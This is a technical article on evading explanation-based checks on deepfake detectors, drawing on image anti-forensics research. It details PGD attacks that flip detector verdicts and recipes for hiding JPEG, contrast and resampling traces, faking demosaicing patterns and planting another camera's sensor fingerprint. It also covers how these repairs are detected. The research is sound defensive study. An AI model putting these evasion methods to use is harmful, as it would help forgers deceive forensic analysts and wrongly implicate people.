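# Can explanation-based checks on deepfake detectors be evaded? The evidence from image anti-forensics

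## Detectors, saliency maps and what an attacker may know

A deepfake detector is a program that classifies a picture of a face as real or fake. Most current detectors are neural networks trained on large collections of genuine and manipulated faces. Like any classifier, they make mistakes on their own, but an attacker can also cause mistakes deliberately.

In *Adversarial Deepfakes* (2020), Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues took frames from a fake video made with Face2Face, a program that transfers one person's expressions onto another person's face. A detector built on XceptionNet, a standard image-recognition network, correctly labelled the frames fake. The researchers then changed the pixel values by amounts too small for a viewer to notice, and the same detector labelled the frames real. One possible defence is an *explanation-based check*, a second test that uses the detector's *saliency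 map*, often together with the image, to determine whether someone altered the image to fool the detector. A saliency map scores how much each pixel contributed to the verdict, and the hope is that the alteration will make the map look odd even though the face looks normal.

Can an attacker who knows about the second test, or can guess how it works, produce a fake face that passes both? Image forensics researchers have studied a similar problem for two decades. Taking the attacker's side, they have worked out which statistics a test for edited or synthetic photographs measures, and restored those statistics in doctored images. The parallel is not exact, because a forensic test measures the picture, whereas a saliency map depends on both the picture and the detector.

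### Traces, logits and the standard attack

Forensic tests detect *forensic traces*, the statistical regularities that a camera, an edit, compression or a generator leaves in an image. Al-Fehani and Al-Kuwari (2024) survey many of them in *Recent Advances in Digital Image and Video Forensics, Anti-forensics and Counter Anti-forensics*. Small flaws in a camera's sensor leave a faint noise pattern in every photograph it takes. Demosaicing, the step in which a camera fills in colour values that its sensor did not record, leaves its own pattern, and so does compressing a JPEG file twice. *Anti-forensics*, also called counter-forensics, means altering an image so that a forensic test gives a wrong result about its origin or history. One test uses demosaicing patterns as evidence that a picture came from a camera, and Al-Fehani and Al-Kuwari point out that applying a colour filter to a generated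 image could make the test wrong.

In the older tests, a person chose which trace to look for. A neural detector learns its own traces during training, and saliency maps are appealing partly because the detector's designers usually cannot list those traces. The designers can read the network's output directly. For each label, the network computes a *logit*, the raw score before it is converted to a probability. An image $x$ has two logits, $Z_{\text{fake}}(x)$ and $Z_{\text{real}}(x)$, and the detector assigns the label with the larger one.

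An attacker who starts from a fake face therefore wants the "real" logit to overtake the "fake" one while the picture stays visibly the same. The *perturbation budget*, written ε, is the largest change per pixel that the attacker allows. Hussain and colleagues set it at 16/255, so no pixel could move by more than 16 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. They minimised the loss

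$$L(x) = \max\big(Z_{\text{fake}}(x) - Z_{\text{real}}(x),\ 0\big)$$

with a repeated gradient step. The general form of this method is *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard way to test a network. For a loss that the attacker wants to lower, the update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^{t} - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t}))\big)$$

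The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for every pixel, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. PGD keeps only the sign and moves every pixel by the same small step α the other way. The projection $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ then pulls back any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value, and the cycle repeats. (Mądry and colleagues write the formula with a plus sign, because their attacker raises the loss on the correct label.)

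The loss reaches zero as soon as the verdict flips, so the attack stops just past the decision boundary. The loss has no term for the saliency map, so any change to the map is a by-product. In a *joint attack*, a single perturbation must both change the verdict and control the explanation.

In the 2020 experiments, the plain attack made the XceptionNet detector classify 99.85% of frames as real when the attacker had full access to it and the video stayed uncompressed. The largest change to any pixel in a frame averaged about one brightness step, far below the allowed maximum. An attacker who could only submit images and read the detector's probabilities succeeded on about 95% of frames, using larger changes and an average of 985 queries per frame.

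The problem persists. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as arguably the most widely used attack of its type. In *Improving the Perturbation-Based Explanation of Deepfake Detectors*, Tsigos, Apostolidis and Mezaris (2025) attacked a newer detector using only queries, changing only the three image segments that an explanation method ranked highest. The detector's accuracy on one class of fakes fell from 92.4% to 5.6%. They did this to evaluate explanation methods, but the result also means that a good explanation can show an attacker which parts of an image to change.

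### Four kinds of saliency map

The term "saliency map" covers several formulas, and a check may behave quite differently depending on which one it uses. Below, $S(x)$ is the score to be explained, such as the "fake" logit, and $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$.

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) scored each pixel by the size of the **plain gradient**, $|\partial S/\partial x_i|$, taking the largest value across the colour channels. Computing the whole map takes one backward pass through the network. The map marks the pixels that need the least change to move the score the most. This is close to what the PGD attack computes, except that PGD uses the signs of such derivatives instead of their sizes. Because the map drops the sign, it does not show whether a pixel counts for or against the label.

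**Input times gradient** multiplies the signed derivative by the pixel's value, giving $x_i \cdot \partial S/\partial x_i$. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, explain the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. The multiplication sharpens the map, though some of that sharpness may just be detail from the photograph itself.

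**Integrated gradients.** A derivative taken at one point can miss a pixel that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example, a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so both formulas above give the input no credit, although it is the only thing that raised the output. Their remedy is to choose a baseline $b$, typically a black image, and average the gradient along the straight line from $b$ to $x$:

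$$R_i(x) = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(b + u(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,du$$

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average slope is ½. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives the input its full credit of 1.

**Class activation maps** are computed from the network's last convolutional layer, where each of many "feature maps" $A^k$ records how strongly some learned pattern appears at each place in the image. The best-known version is Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016). It gives each feature map a weight $w_k$, the average gradient of the score over that map, and computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k w_k A^k)$, where ReLU sets negative values to zero so that only evidence for the label remains. The result is a coarse grid, 14 by 14 cells for the networks in the original paper, which the software then stretches over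 the picture.

Integrated gradients have a property that the other maps generally lack. *Completeness* means that a map's pixel scores add up to the detector's score, possibly after subtracting the score of a baseline:

$$\sum_i R_i(x) = S(x) - S(b)$$

In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) note that completeness is also called "summation to delta" and "efficiency". Input times gradient fails it in the flat example, where the score has risen by 1 but the map adds up to 0. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) draws the same contrast for the contributions of units inside a network. Grad-CAM discards negative values, so its map need not add up to the change in score. Completeness ties the map's total to the score but doesn't determine how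 that total is spread over the pixels.

Attribution methods with different formulas can produce similar maps in practice. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that on a linear model, any method that satisfies completeness and two other common axioms is exactly input times gradient. It also cites theory and experiments in which integrated gradients and similar methods behave much like input times gradient on deep ReLU networks. If that holds for deepfake detectors, an attacker who guesses the wrong formula may still get a fairly similar map.

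### Who or what reads the explanation

The main case here is a check in which a trained classifier takes the saliency map as input. Pinhasov, Lapid and colleagues (2024) proposed this design for faces in *XAI-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors*. To evade the check, an attacker needs a map that falls on the right side of this second classifier's decision boundary, even if the map looks senseless to a person. The attacker may be able to compute where that boundary lies.

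An attacker may also have to fool a human analyst who looks at the map. Tsigos and colleagues make their maps for such analysts, as visual clues to why a detector called a face fake. In the 2016 studies by Selvaraju and colleagues, untrained users who saw a refined form of Grad-CAM could tell a stronger network from a weaker one even when both made the same predictions. To get past an analyst, an attacker needs a map that seems plausible for a genuine face. This may be easier or harder than evading a classifier, because a person will overlook fine statistical oddities but may well notice that the map highlights a patch of wallpaper.

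Some forensic tools also produce a *tamper map*, which marks the regions predicted to have been altered. One family of tools, for instance, looks for areas where the camera's sensor noise is missing. A tamper map looks like a saliency map, but it is a prediction about the image, and anyone who knows where the edit was can check it. A saliency map shows which parts of the image influenced the detector's output. If a detector relies on compression artefacts in the background, an accurate saliency map highlights the background, even when the forger changed only the mouth. Evidence about attacks on tamper maps therefore applies only indirectly to saliency maps.

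### What the attacker knows

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, divide what an attacker may know into the training data, the features the system uses, the learning algorithm, and the trained parameters. An attacker with *perfect knowledge* has all of these. An attacker with *limited knowledge* typically knows the features and the type of algorithm, but has neither the data nor the parameters. This attacker usually collects similar data, trains a "surrogate" model, and attacks that, hoping the attack will *transfer*, meaning that it will also succeed against a different model. Biggio and Roli also discuss "zero-knowledge" attackers, who can only send queries, but object to the label because such an attacker still knows what task the system performs, and therefore roughly what data it learned from. If the inputs are images, the attacker also knows that the input features are the pixels.

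Image forensics uses much the same scheme. In *Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection*, Chen, Tondi and colleagues (2018) describe the perfect-knowledge attack as the optimisation problem of finding the image closest to the original for which the analysis gives the wrong answer. *A Transferable Anti-Forensic Attack on Forensic CNNs Using A Generative Adversarial Network* (2021) also counts an attacker as having perfect knowledge if she can train an identical copy of the investigator's network. *SoK* (2024), a review of attackers' knowledge, adds computing resources, source code and training settings to the scheme.

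An explanation-based check gives the attacker more to find out: the formula for the saliency map, its settings (the baseline, the layer and the label being explained), and the classifier that takes the map as input. The most important question is whether the attacker can see the map or only predict it.

An attacker who has the detector's parameters and knows the saliency map's formula can compute the map for any candidate image and adjust the image until the map looks the way they want. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018) attributes the success of such attacks to maps that describe only part of what the classifier does. Methods such as LIME, SHAP, SOBOL and RISE do not require the parameters. They alter parts of the image and record how the detector's output changes, so anyone who can query the detector can run them.

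Other attackers have no access to the detector, or do not know which kind of map the defender uses. They have to compute a map on a surrogate and hope that it resembles the real one. Both the changed verdict and the controlled map must then transfer to the defender's system, and the verdict can transfer even when the map does not. Defenders may therefore want to keep the check secret, although Böhme and Kirchner (2012) warned in *Counter-Forensics* that the advantages of secrecy in forensics are "only temporary and highly uncertain".

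### Robustness and security

Böhme and Kirchner also distinguish between a forensic algorithm's robustness and its security, which are easy to confuse in test results. *Robustness* is how reliably the algorithm works on images that have undergone legitimate processing, such as the resizing and JPEG compression applied to most pictures on the internet. *Security* is how reliably it detects illegitimate processing that someone has deliberately concealed. Security requires robustness, because otherwise a forger could remove the traces by compressing the picture. But robustness is not sufficient, because a forger who knows which statistics the test relies on can alter the image specifically to defeat it.

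In 2020, Hussain and colleagues attacked deepfake detectors and saved the altered videos with MJPEG compression. Compression looked like a partial defence, because it cut the plain attack's success against XceptionNet from 99.85% to 58.46% of frames. They then optimised the perturbation to survive blurring, noise, shifting and resizing, and success on compressed video rose to about 98%. Part of the gain came from larger changes to the pixels. When the changes were the same size, success on compressed video, averaged over the types of fake, was 75% for the plain attack and 85% for the more robust one.

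An *adaptive attack* is one designed with knowledge of the defence it must evade. Hussain and colleagues argue that anyone who wants to use a detector in practice should first test it against such an attack. The same applies to a check based on saliency maps. Showing that it catches PGD perturbations made without considering the map is useful, but does not measure security in Böhme and Kirchner's sense, because the attacker was not trying to evade the check.

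## How anti-forensics restores the statistics a detector tests

Image forensics has a long record of attackers who knew the test they had to pass. Typically, the picture already shows what the forger wants, but some statistic would still reveal the editing. JPEG compression is a good example to work through in detail because a few lines of arithmetic can describe both the trace and its repair.

Most pictures on the internet have been compressed, so whether a forger needs to hide compression depends on what the forger claims about the picture. Böhme and Kirchner imagine a dispute over a traffic accident in which one side produces what it calls the original raw files. Raw files have never been through JPEG, so JPEG traces in them would suggest a counterfeit. A forger may also want to claim that a picture came from a different camera. Manufacturers use different JPEG settings, so one published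 procedure removes the old compression traces and then compresses the picture again with the claimed camera's settings.

### The gaps that compression leaves

A JPEG encoder divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. It then rewrites each block as a sum of 64 fixed wave patterns, ranging from a flat patch to a fine checkerboard. The amount of each pattern is its *coefficient*, and this step is called the *discrete cosine transform* (DCT). No information has been lost yet, because adding the patterns together in these amounts gives the original block.

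The loss comes from rounding. The encoder divides each coefficient $y$ by a step $q$ and keeps only the nearest integer, and the decoder later multiplies that integer by $q$ again:

$$\tilde{y} = \mathrm{round}(y/q), \qquad \hat{y} = q\,\tilde{y}$$

With a step of $q = 10$, a coefficient of 13.7 is stored as 1 and decoded as 10, as is every other value between 5 and 15. Each of the 64 patterns has its own step, and lower quality settings use larger steps.

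If a photograph has never been compressed, the histogram of one pattern's coefficients, collected from every block, is a smooth peak centred on zero. In a decompressed JPEG, the coefficients pile up at multiples of $q$, with gaps between them. Saving the picture in another format does not help the forger, because an analyst can cut it into blocks again, repeat the transform and look for the gaps. The decoder rounds every pixel to a whole brightness value, which scatters the recomputed coefficients slightly around the multiples of $q$, but the scatter is too small to fill the gaps, even when $q$ is only 2.

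### Filling the gaps

In 2010 Matthew Stamm, K. J. Ray Liu and two colleagues published a way to fill them, which Böhme and Kirchner describe in their survey. It relies on a known regularity of photographs: for every pattern except the flat one, the coefficients follow a Laplace distribution fairly closely. The density is

$$f(y) = \frac{\lambda}{2}\, e^{-\lambda |y|}$$

where a larger λ means that the values cluster more tightly around zero.

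The forger has only the rounded coefficients, but these are enough to estimate λ. If the original values followed the Laplace curve, the share of them that rounds to the integer $k$ is the area under the curve between $(k-\tfrac12)q$ and $(k+\tfrac12)q$. Working out the integral gives

$$p_0 = 1 - e^{-\lambda q/2}, \qquad p_k = \tfrac12\left(e^{\lambda q/2} - e^{-\lambda q/2}\right)e^{-\lambda q |k|} \quad (k \neq 0)$$

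For each pattern, the forger counts the number of coefficients, $n_k$, at each multiple of $q$ and picks the λ that makes those counts most probable by maximising $\sum_k n_k \log p_k$.

Next comes the noise. Take a coefficient that the file stored as $k$. Its original value lay somewhere in the interval $I_k$ from $(k-\tfrac12)q$ to $(k+\tfrac12)q$, and the forger cannot know where. So the forger draws a new value $z$ at random from the slice of the Laplace curve above that interval, scaled up so that its area is 1:

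$$g_k(z) = \frac{f(z)}{p_k} \quad \text{for } z \in I_k$$

The noise added to the coefficient is the difference $z - \hat{y}$.

It is easy to check that this repairs the histogram. A share $p_k$ of the coefficients receives a value from $g_k$, so the density of the repaired coefficients is $\sum_k p_k\, g_k(z)$. Any particular $z$ lies in just one interval, so only one term of the sum is not zero, and in that term $p_k$ cancels:

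$$p_k \cdot \frac{f(z)}{p_k} = f(z)$$

The result is the Laplace curve, with no gaps or peaks, but the match is exact only if the share of coefficients in each bin $k$ equals the model's prediction, $p_k$. If the true share is $h_k$ instead, the repaired density in that bin is $(h_k/p_k)\,f(z)$, and the histogram has a small step wherever that ratio changes from one bin to the next.

The noise also has a strict limit. The original value $y$ lay in $I_k$, since otherwise it would have rounded to a different integer, and the new value $z$ lies in $I_k$ as well. The interval is $q$ wide, so $z$ cannot be further than $q$ from $y$. (Turning the coefficients back into whole-numbered pixels adds a little rounding error on top.)

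The repair doubles the largest possible error, which would otherwise be $q/2$. Under the Laplace model it also roughly doubles the average squared error, because $y$ and $z$ behave like two independent draws from the same slice. The repair brings the picture's histogram closer to that of an uncompressed photograph, but it recovers none of the detail that compression destroyed and moves the picture slightly further from the original.

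Suppose $q = 10$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, so that $\lambda q = 1$. The model then gives these shares:

| Stored integer | Value after decompression | Share of coefficients | Range after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 39.3% | −5 to 5 |
| 1 and −1 | 10 and −10 | 19.2% each | 5 to 15, and −15 to −5 |
| 2 and −2 | 20 and −20 | 7.1% each | 15 to 25, and −25 to −15 |
| 3 and −3 | 30 and −30 | 2.6% each | 25 to 35, and −35 to −25 |

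Before the repair, a histogram of 1,000 such coefficients has about 393 at 0, 192 at 10 and none in between. Afterwards, about 32 lie between 4 and 5 and about 29 between 5 and 6, so the histogram is smooth across the border between the two bins. The coefficient that started at 13.7 and came back as 10 might now be 6.2. Its error would then be 7.5, up from 3.7 but still within the limit of 10.

The shape of the noise matters as much as its size. Evenly spread noise would also fill the gaps, but it would produce a staircase, dropping suddenly from about 39 coefficients per unit of width in the zero bin to 19 just outside it. Stamm and Liu's noise is weighted towards zero, like the Laplace curve, so about 62% of the coefficients at 10 move down and the rest move up. The flat pattern, which records a block's average brightness, has no such curve to copy, so the forger uses evenly spread noise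 for it.

### How well it worked

Stamm and Liu's group tested the repair on 244 images compressed at JPEG qualities of 90, 70 and 50. After repairing the images, they used a program to estimate the step $q$ for each pattern, and counted an image as compressed if any estimate was above 1. The program still detected compression in 4% of the images at quality 90, 7% at quality 70 and 18% at quality 50.

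Böhme and Kirchner point out that the original publication gave no false positive rate, which makes the figures hard to interpret. If the program also flags 4% of photographs that have never been compressed, then at quality 90 the repaired images are no more suspicious than those photographs. If it never flags such photographs, the forger runs a real 4% risk of detection. The publication didn't give detection rates for unrepaired images either, though Böhme and Kirchner think these were probably close to 100%.

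The rise to 18% at the lowest quality may partly reflect a limit of the method. When the steps are large, every coefficient of a fine pattern can round to zero. The most probable λ is then infinite, so the slice shrinks to a single point and the forger has no noise to add.

There is little evidence on image quality. The group reported a *peak signal-to-noise ratio* (PSNR), where higher means less distortion, for only a single example. It was 41.6 decibels, or a typical error of about 2 brightness steps out of 255. Later papers dispute both the visual quality of the repaired images and the claim that no statistic can reveal them.

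JPEG also leaves faint edges along the borders of the 8-by-8 blocks, because the encoder rounds each block without regard to its neighbours. The histogram repair does not address these edges, so the same researchers removed them with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, and then added a small amount of random noise. A mild version, with a 3-by-3 neighbourhood, did better at quality 70 and above than the best existing method for improving the look of blocky pictures. A stronger version, with a 5-by-5 neighbourhood and slightly more noise, hid compression from the detector even when a viewer would definitely notice it, but failed at quality 10. The detector in these tests measured only one kind of blockiness, and the researchers did not try the attack against a test for median filtering.

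### Contrast and resampling

Contrast enhancement leaves gaps and peaks in an image's brightness histogram, which counts the pixels at each brightness level. Gamma correction, a common form of contrast enhancement, replaces a brightness $x$ with $255\,(x/255)^{\gamma}$ and rounds the result. With γ = 1.2, 253 stays at 253 but 252 becomes 251, so no pixel lands on 252. Both 6 and 7 become 3, while only 8 becomes 4, so the bin at 3 collects about twice as many pixels as the bin at 4. One standard detector computes the frequency spectrum of the histogram, where these abrupt jumps produce strong high frequencies.

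Gang Cao and colleagues designed a repair in *Anti-forensics of contrast enhancement in digital images* (2010). They identify the levels that will become gaps or peaks. Then, before the final rounding, they add random noise to the pixels at those and neighboring levels, so that some pixels fall into the gaps and others leave the peaks. Noise with a standard deviation of one brightness step was enough.

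In a test with 693 natural images, the detector caught every ordinary contrast enhancement, at all four values of γ, when its threshold allowed 10% false positives. The repair defeated the detector at that threshold, and at 5% false positives the detector caught none of the repaired images. Repaired images typically differed from ordinary enhanced images by roughly one brightness step per pixel, with an average PSNR of about 47.5 decibels.

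Cao's method is what Böhme and Kirchner call an *integrated* attack, because the forger replaces the editing step with a version that leaves no trace. A *post-processing* attack, such as the JPEG repair, cleans up an image after the editing. Cao's method also works this way, but with slightly lower image quality. The forger must estimate where the gaps were and add noise to brightness values that the software has already rounded, so the two errors add up, whereas in the integrated version they partly cancel. Later methods repaired more than the histogram because traditional methods can leave detectable traces in the pixels, as Zou, Yang and colleagues (2021) observe in *Anti-Forensics of Image Contrast Enhancement Based on Generative Adversarial Network*.

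Resizing or rotating part of a picture, say to fit a pasted face onto a different head, leaves a periodic trace. Suppose a row of pixels has the values 10, 20, 40 and software doubles its length by linear interpolation. The new row is 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, and every second value is the average of its two neighbours. At 105% of the original size the relation is less obvious, but the interpolation weights still repeat every 21 pixels. Popescu and Farid (2005), in *Exposing digital forgeries by detecting traces of re-sampling*, showed how to find such correlations automatically in any part of an image. Detectors of this type predict each pixel from its neighbours. In a resampled region the prediction error rises and falls at regular intervals, so a frequency analysis of the errors shows sharp peaks.

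To hide resampling, a forger has to break the regularity without spoiling the picture. Kirchner and Böhme (2008), in *Hiding Traces of Resampling in Digital Images*, do this by treating coarse content and fine detail differently:

1. They resample the whole picture in the ordinary way and then apply a median filter. The filter is non-linear, so it disrupts the fixed weighted sums that the detector looks for, but it also blurs the picture.
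2. They extract the fine detail from the original picture by subtracting a median-filtered copy.
3. They resample this detail separately, shifting each target position by a small random amount so that the interpolation weights no longer repeat.
4. They add the detail back to the filtered picture.

The random shifts alone would make sharp edges look jagged, so the method uses an edge detector to reduce the shifts near edges. It controls horizontal and vertical shifts separately, so that a horizontal edge doesn't visibly wobble up and down but positions along it still vary enough to hide the pattern.

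The researchers tested the method on up to 200 images, with a threshold that allowed 1% false positives. The detector reliably caught ordinary rotation, enlargement and moderate reduction. After the attack it still caught 10 to 20% of the images, a considerable risk for a forger relying on the method. The attack also distorted images more than the one for contrast did. The PSNR was about 40 decibels for rotation and between 30 and 40 for scaling, where 30 decibels corresponds to a typical difference of about 8 brightness steps from an ordinarily resampled picture. Böhme and Kirchner suspected that the method leaves new traces, and *Revealing Traces of Image Resampling and Resampling Antiforensics* (2017) later presented a detector for them.

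### Putting back the traces of a camera

Some tests look for traces that an honest photograph should have. Editing destroys such traces, and the forger has to rebuild them.

One example is the pattern left by demosaicing, in which the camera works out two of the three colour values at each pixel from neighbouring pixels. In an untouched photograph, these values are therefore predictable from the recorded ones, in an arrangement that repeats across the image. A crude way to restore this pattern after editing is to discard the values that a sensor would not have recorded and interpolate them again, but this loses most of the information in the edited picture. On the usual sensor layout, only one red value in four would be kept.

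Kirchner and Böhme (2009), in *Synthesis of color filter array pattern in digital images*, keep the distortion lower by turning the repair into a least-squares problem. Write the edited red channel as one long column of numbers $v$, and let the matrix $H$ contain the camera's interpolation weights. If $s$ is a set of raw sensor values, then $Hs$ is a red channel with a perfect demosaicing pattern. The forger looks for the $s$ that brings $Hs$ as close as possible to the edited picture:

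$$\min_s \lVert v - Hs \rVert^2, \qquad s = (H^{T}H)^{-1}H^{T}v$$

The channels with a perfect pattern form a flat subspace within the space of all channels, and the formula projects the edited channel perpendicularly onto it. The matrix has a row for every pixel, so inverting it directly is impractical for a picture of normal size. But each pixel depends on only a few neighbours, so nearly all the entries of $H$ are zero and the rest follow a regular layout. The researchers used this structure to derive approximate solutions whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of pixels.

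A detector scored 1,000 original images, 1,000 manipulated ones and 1,000 repaired with a synthetic pattern. A cutoff of 0.4 separated the originals from the manipulated images perfectly, but every repaired image scored on the authentic side. The median PSNR was higher than with the crude repair, by 1.2 decibels in the red channel and 0.9 decibels in the green.

But the repaired images tended to score higher than real photographs, so by this measure they looked more authentic. Böhme and Kirchner attribute this to the processing a camera does after demosaicing, which slightly disturbs the pattern in a real photograph. The repair imitates only the demosaicing step, so it leaves a cleaner pattern than a real camera does. An analyst who only checks whether the score exceeds 0.4 will not notice the difference, but one who knows how high real photographs usually score may become suspicious.

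With sensor noise, the forger has to both remove one camera's trace and insert another's. The noise pattern comes largely from small, lasting differences in how sensitive the sensor's pixels are to light. To test whether a camera took a picture, the analyst averages the noise from many of that camera's photographs into a "fingerprint", extracts the noise from the suspect picture with a filter, and correlates the two.

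Thomas Gloe, Kirchner, Böhme and a fourth colleague published an attack on this test in 2007. It assumes that the forger has the camera that really took the picture. The forger photographs complete darkness several times and averages the results into a dark frame $D_A$, which records the signal that each pixel produces without any light. Pictures of an evenly lit surface, minus the dark frame, give a map of sensitivities $F_A$. With these maps the forger removes the fingerprint of camera A from an image $I$, and then adds that of camera B:

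$$I_{\text{clean}} = \frac{I - D_A}{\alpha F_A}, \qquad I_{\text{fake}} = \alpha\, I_{\text{clean}} F_B + D_B$$

The number α keeps the average brightness the same. If the sensitivities are scaled so that their average and α are both 1, a pixel that is 2% more sensitive than average and reads 1 in the dark gives 103 for light that should give 100. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 1.02 restores the value of 100. If the same pixel in camera B is 1% less sensitive than average and reads 0 in the dark, the forged value is 99.

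The researchers applied this to 350 images from a Canon S70, using 20 dark and 20 evenly lit pictures. Removing the fingerprint lowered the correlation almost to the level of unrelated cameras. After they added the fingerprint of a Canon S45, the images correlated strongly with that camera, as its genuine pictures did. The two sets of correlations had somewhat different distributions, but an analyst with only a few pictures would struggle to tell them apart.

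The average PSNR was below 30 decibels, the lowest of the attacks discussed here, but this overstates the damage. Dividing out the sensitivities is a recognised way to improve a photograph, and even changes that improve an image lower its PSNR. Other researchers have since repeated the attack, including on phone cameras.

A forger who cannot get hold of camera B can replace the two maps with an estimate of the camera's fingerprint made from photographs on the internet. This is riskier, because an analyst who finds the same photographs can test whether the forger used them. The attack also targeted an early version of the fingerprint test, and as of 2012 Böhme and Kirchner knew of no adaptation to the stronger version that had replaced it.

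### What the attacker has to match

In each of these cases the forger knew which statistic the analyst would compute, and that statistic captured very little of the image. Böhme and Kirchner (2016), in *Media Forensics*, explain that the probability distribution of all authentic images has far too many dimensions for anyone to write down. Analysts therefore test separate assumptions about how cameras and software behave, and each test projects the image onto a few dimensions in which they can measure the difference between authentic and forged pictures. The contrast test reduces a picture with millions of pixels to 256 counts, and the sensor test reduces it to one correlation for each camera. The forger has to get these numbers right and can otherwise make any change a viewer won't notice. As Böhme and Kirchner had argued in their earlier survey, the more restricted the analyst's model of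 an image is, the easier the forger's task becomes.

They also define what complete success would look like. Let $P_0$ be the distribution of the images that the forger wants to imitate and $P_1$ that of the forged ones. The attack is ε-reliable (this ε has nothing to do with the perturbation budget) if

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_0, P_1) = \sum_I P_0(I) \log \frac{P_0(I)}{P_1(I)} \le \varepsilon$$

The sum runs over all possible images and measures how far apart the two distributions are. If it is zero, no test can separate them. Nobody can compute it for whole images, because both distributions are unknown, but it can be computed for the histogram of a single JPEG coefficient. If the Laplace model were exact, Stamm and Liu's repair would make the divergence zero for that histogram. However, the repair draws the noise for each coefficient separately, so it does nothing to restore relations between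 neighbouring blocks that the histogram does not record.

Matching a distribution requires less knowledge of the detector than crossing a threshold. The JPEG forger only needs to know that the test uses coefficient histograms. A histogram that follows the natural curve passes at any threshold, so the forger does not need to have the analyst's software or know how large a gap the analyst considers suspicious. In the terms used for attacks on neural networks, this is limited knowledge, and in most of these cases the forger could get it from a published paper.

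A check on a saliency map also makes a low-dimensional decision, because its classifier reduces the whole map to a single score. But an attacker cannot simply copy the JPEG method. No known formula describes the saliency maps of authentic photographs as the Laplace distribution describes JPEG coefficients, so the attacker has no ready-made distribution to sample from. The JPEG forger could also change each coefficient without affecting the others, whereas changing one pixel can alter a neural detector's saliency map in many places and shift the real-or-fake classification that the attacker is trying to control.

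## How the repair is itself detected, and what several tests at once cost the attacker

A repair changes the image, so it can leave a trace of its own. After Stamm and Liu's group published their method for hiding JPEG compression, other researchers began testing for the method instead of the compression.

### The JPEG contest

In 2011 Lai and Böhme built a test that exploits a flaw in the repair, which has no noise to add when every coefficient of a fine pattern has rounded to zero. *Image counter-forensics based on feature injection* (Iuliani, Rossetto and colleagues, 2014) summarises the test as examining the size of the high-frequency coefficients and the number of zeros among them. An uncompressed photograph has at least some sensor noise in its finest patterns, whereas a repaired one may have none. Lai and Böhme then fixed the flaw by filling in a substitute wherever the estimate was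 missing, and later found a second test that detected the fixed version.

Giuseppe Valenzise, Marco Tagliasacchi and Stefano Tubaro compressed the suspect picture again at a range of quality settings and measured how noisy each result was. The repair moves a coefficient only within the interval that rounds to the same multiple of the step $q$, so compressing again with that step removes the noise. The coefficient that started at 13.7 came back from compression as 10 and became 6.2 after the repair. With a step of 10, 6.2 rounds back to 10, the value in the old JPEG file. With a step of 3, it becomes 6, and most of the added noise survives. The noise therefore reappears as the analyst raises the quality past the setting that the forger wanted to hide, whereas a photograph that has never been compressed has no such setting.

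Valenzise, Tagliasacchi and Tubaro (2013), in *Revealing the Traces of JPEG Compression Anti-Forensics*, then presented a detector that works for any set of 64 steps used in the original compression. It averaged 93% accuracy on a large set of images, and over 99% when nearly lossless compression was excluded. These images should be hard to detect because the noise can't move a coefficient by more than $q$, so steps of 1 or 2 leave hardly any noise to find. With such light compression, the attacker also has little to hide.

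The same three researchers, Valenzise, Tagliasacchi and Tubaro (2014), replied on the attacker's side in *Detectability-quality trade-off in JPEG counter-forensics*. They added the noise as before and then ran a denoising program over the picture. When that program was designed for JPEG images, the published detectors did no better than guessing. Automatic tools that rate a picture without comparing it to the original also could not reliably detect an attack from the loss of quality. These results were obtained against detectors that existed before the attack, as were those for the original repair in 2010.

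A forger can also make a trace too perfect, as with the synthetic demosaicing patterns that scored higher than real ones. An analyst can exploit this by setting an upper limit on the score as well as a lower one. Böhme and Kirchner suggest that the forger could respond by blending the repaired picture with the unrepaired one until the scores fall in the normal range, but they knew of no research that had tried it.

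### The triangle test

Defenders developed a stronger test using sensor noise. Suppose Eve wants to frame Alice as the photographer of a picture $J$, which Eve took with another camera. She collects $N$ photographs that Alice has posted online, estimates the fingerprint of Alice's camera from them, and inserts it into $J$. The ordinary fingerprint test now matches $J$ to Alice's camera.

Goljan, Fridrich and Chen, in *Sensor Noise Camera Identification*, showed in 2010 how Alice could defend herself. A filter separates each photograph $I$ into a smooth picture and a noise residual $W_I$, which consists of two parts:

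$$W_I = a\,I K + \Theta_I$$

Here $K$ is the camera's true fingerprint, $a$ is a content-dependent factor that weakens it, and $\Theta_I$ is random noise unique to this photograph. Eve estimates $K$ by averaging the residuals. Averaging only reduces the random parts, so her fake fingerprint still contains roughly a $1/N$ share of every $\Theta_I$. When she plants it in $J$, the forged picture $J'$ picks up a faint copy of the random noise from each photograph she used.

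Alice looks for these copies. She takes new photographs with her camera to get a clean estimate $K_A$ of the fingerprint, and then calculates three correlations, one for each side of a triangle: between $W_I$ and $K_A$, between $W_{J'}$ and $K_A$, and between $W_I$ and $W_{J'}$. If the two pictures share nothing except the fingerprint, the first two correlations predict the third:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{\mu}{Q^2}\;\mathrm{corr}(W_I, K_A)\;\mathrm{corr}(W_{J'}, K_A)$$

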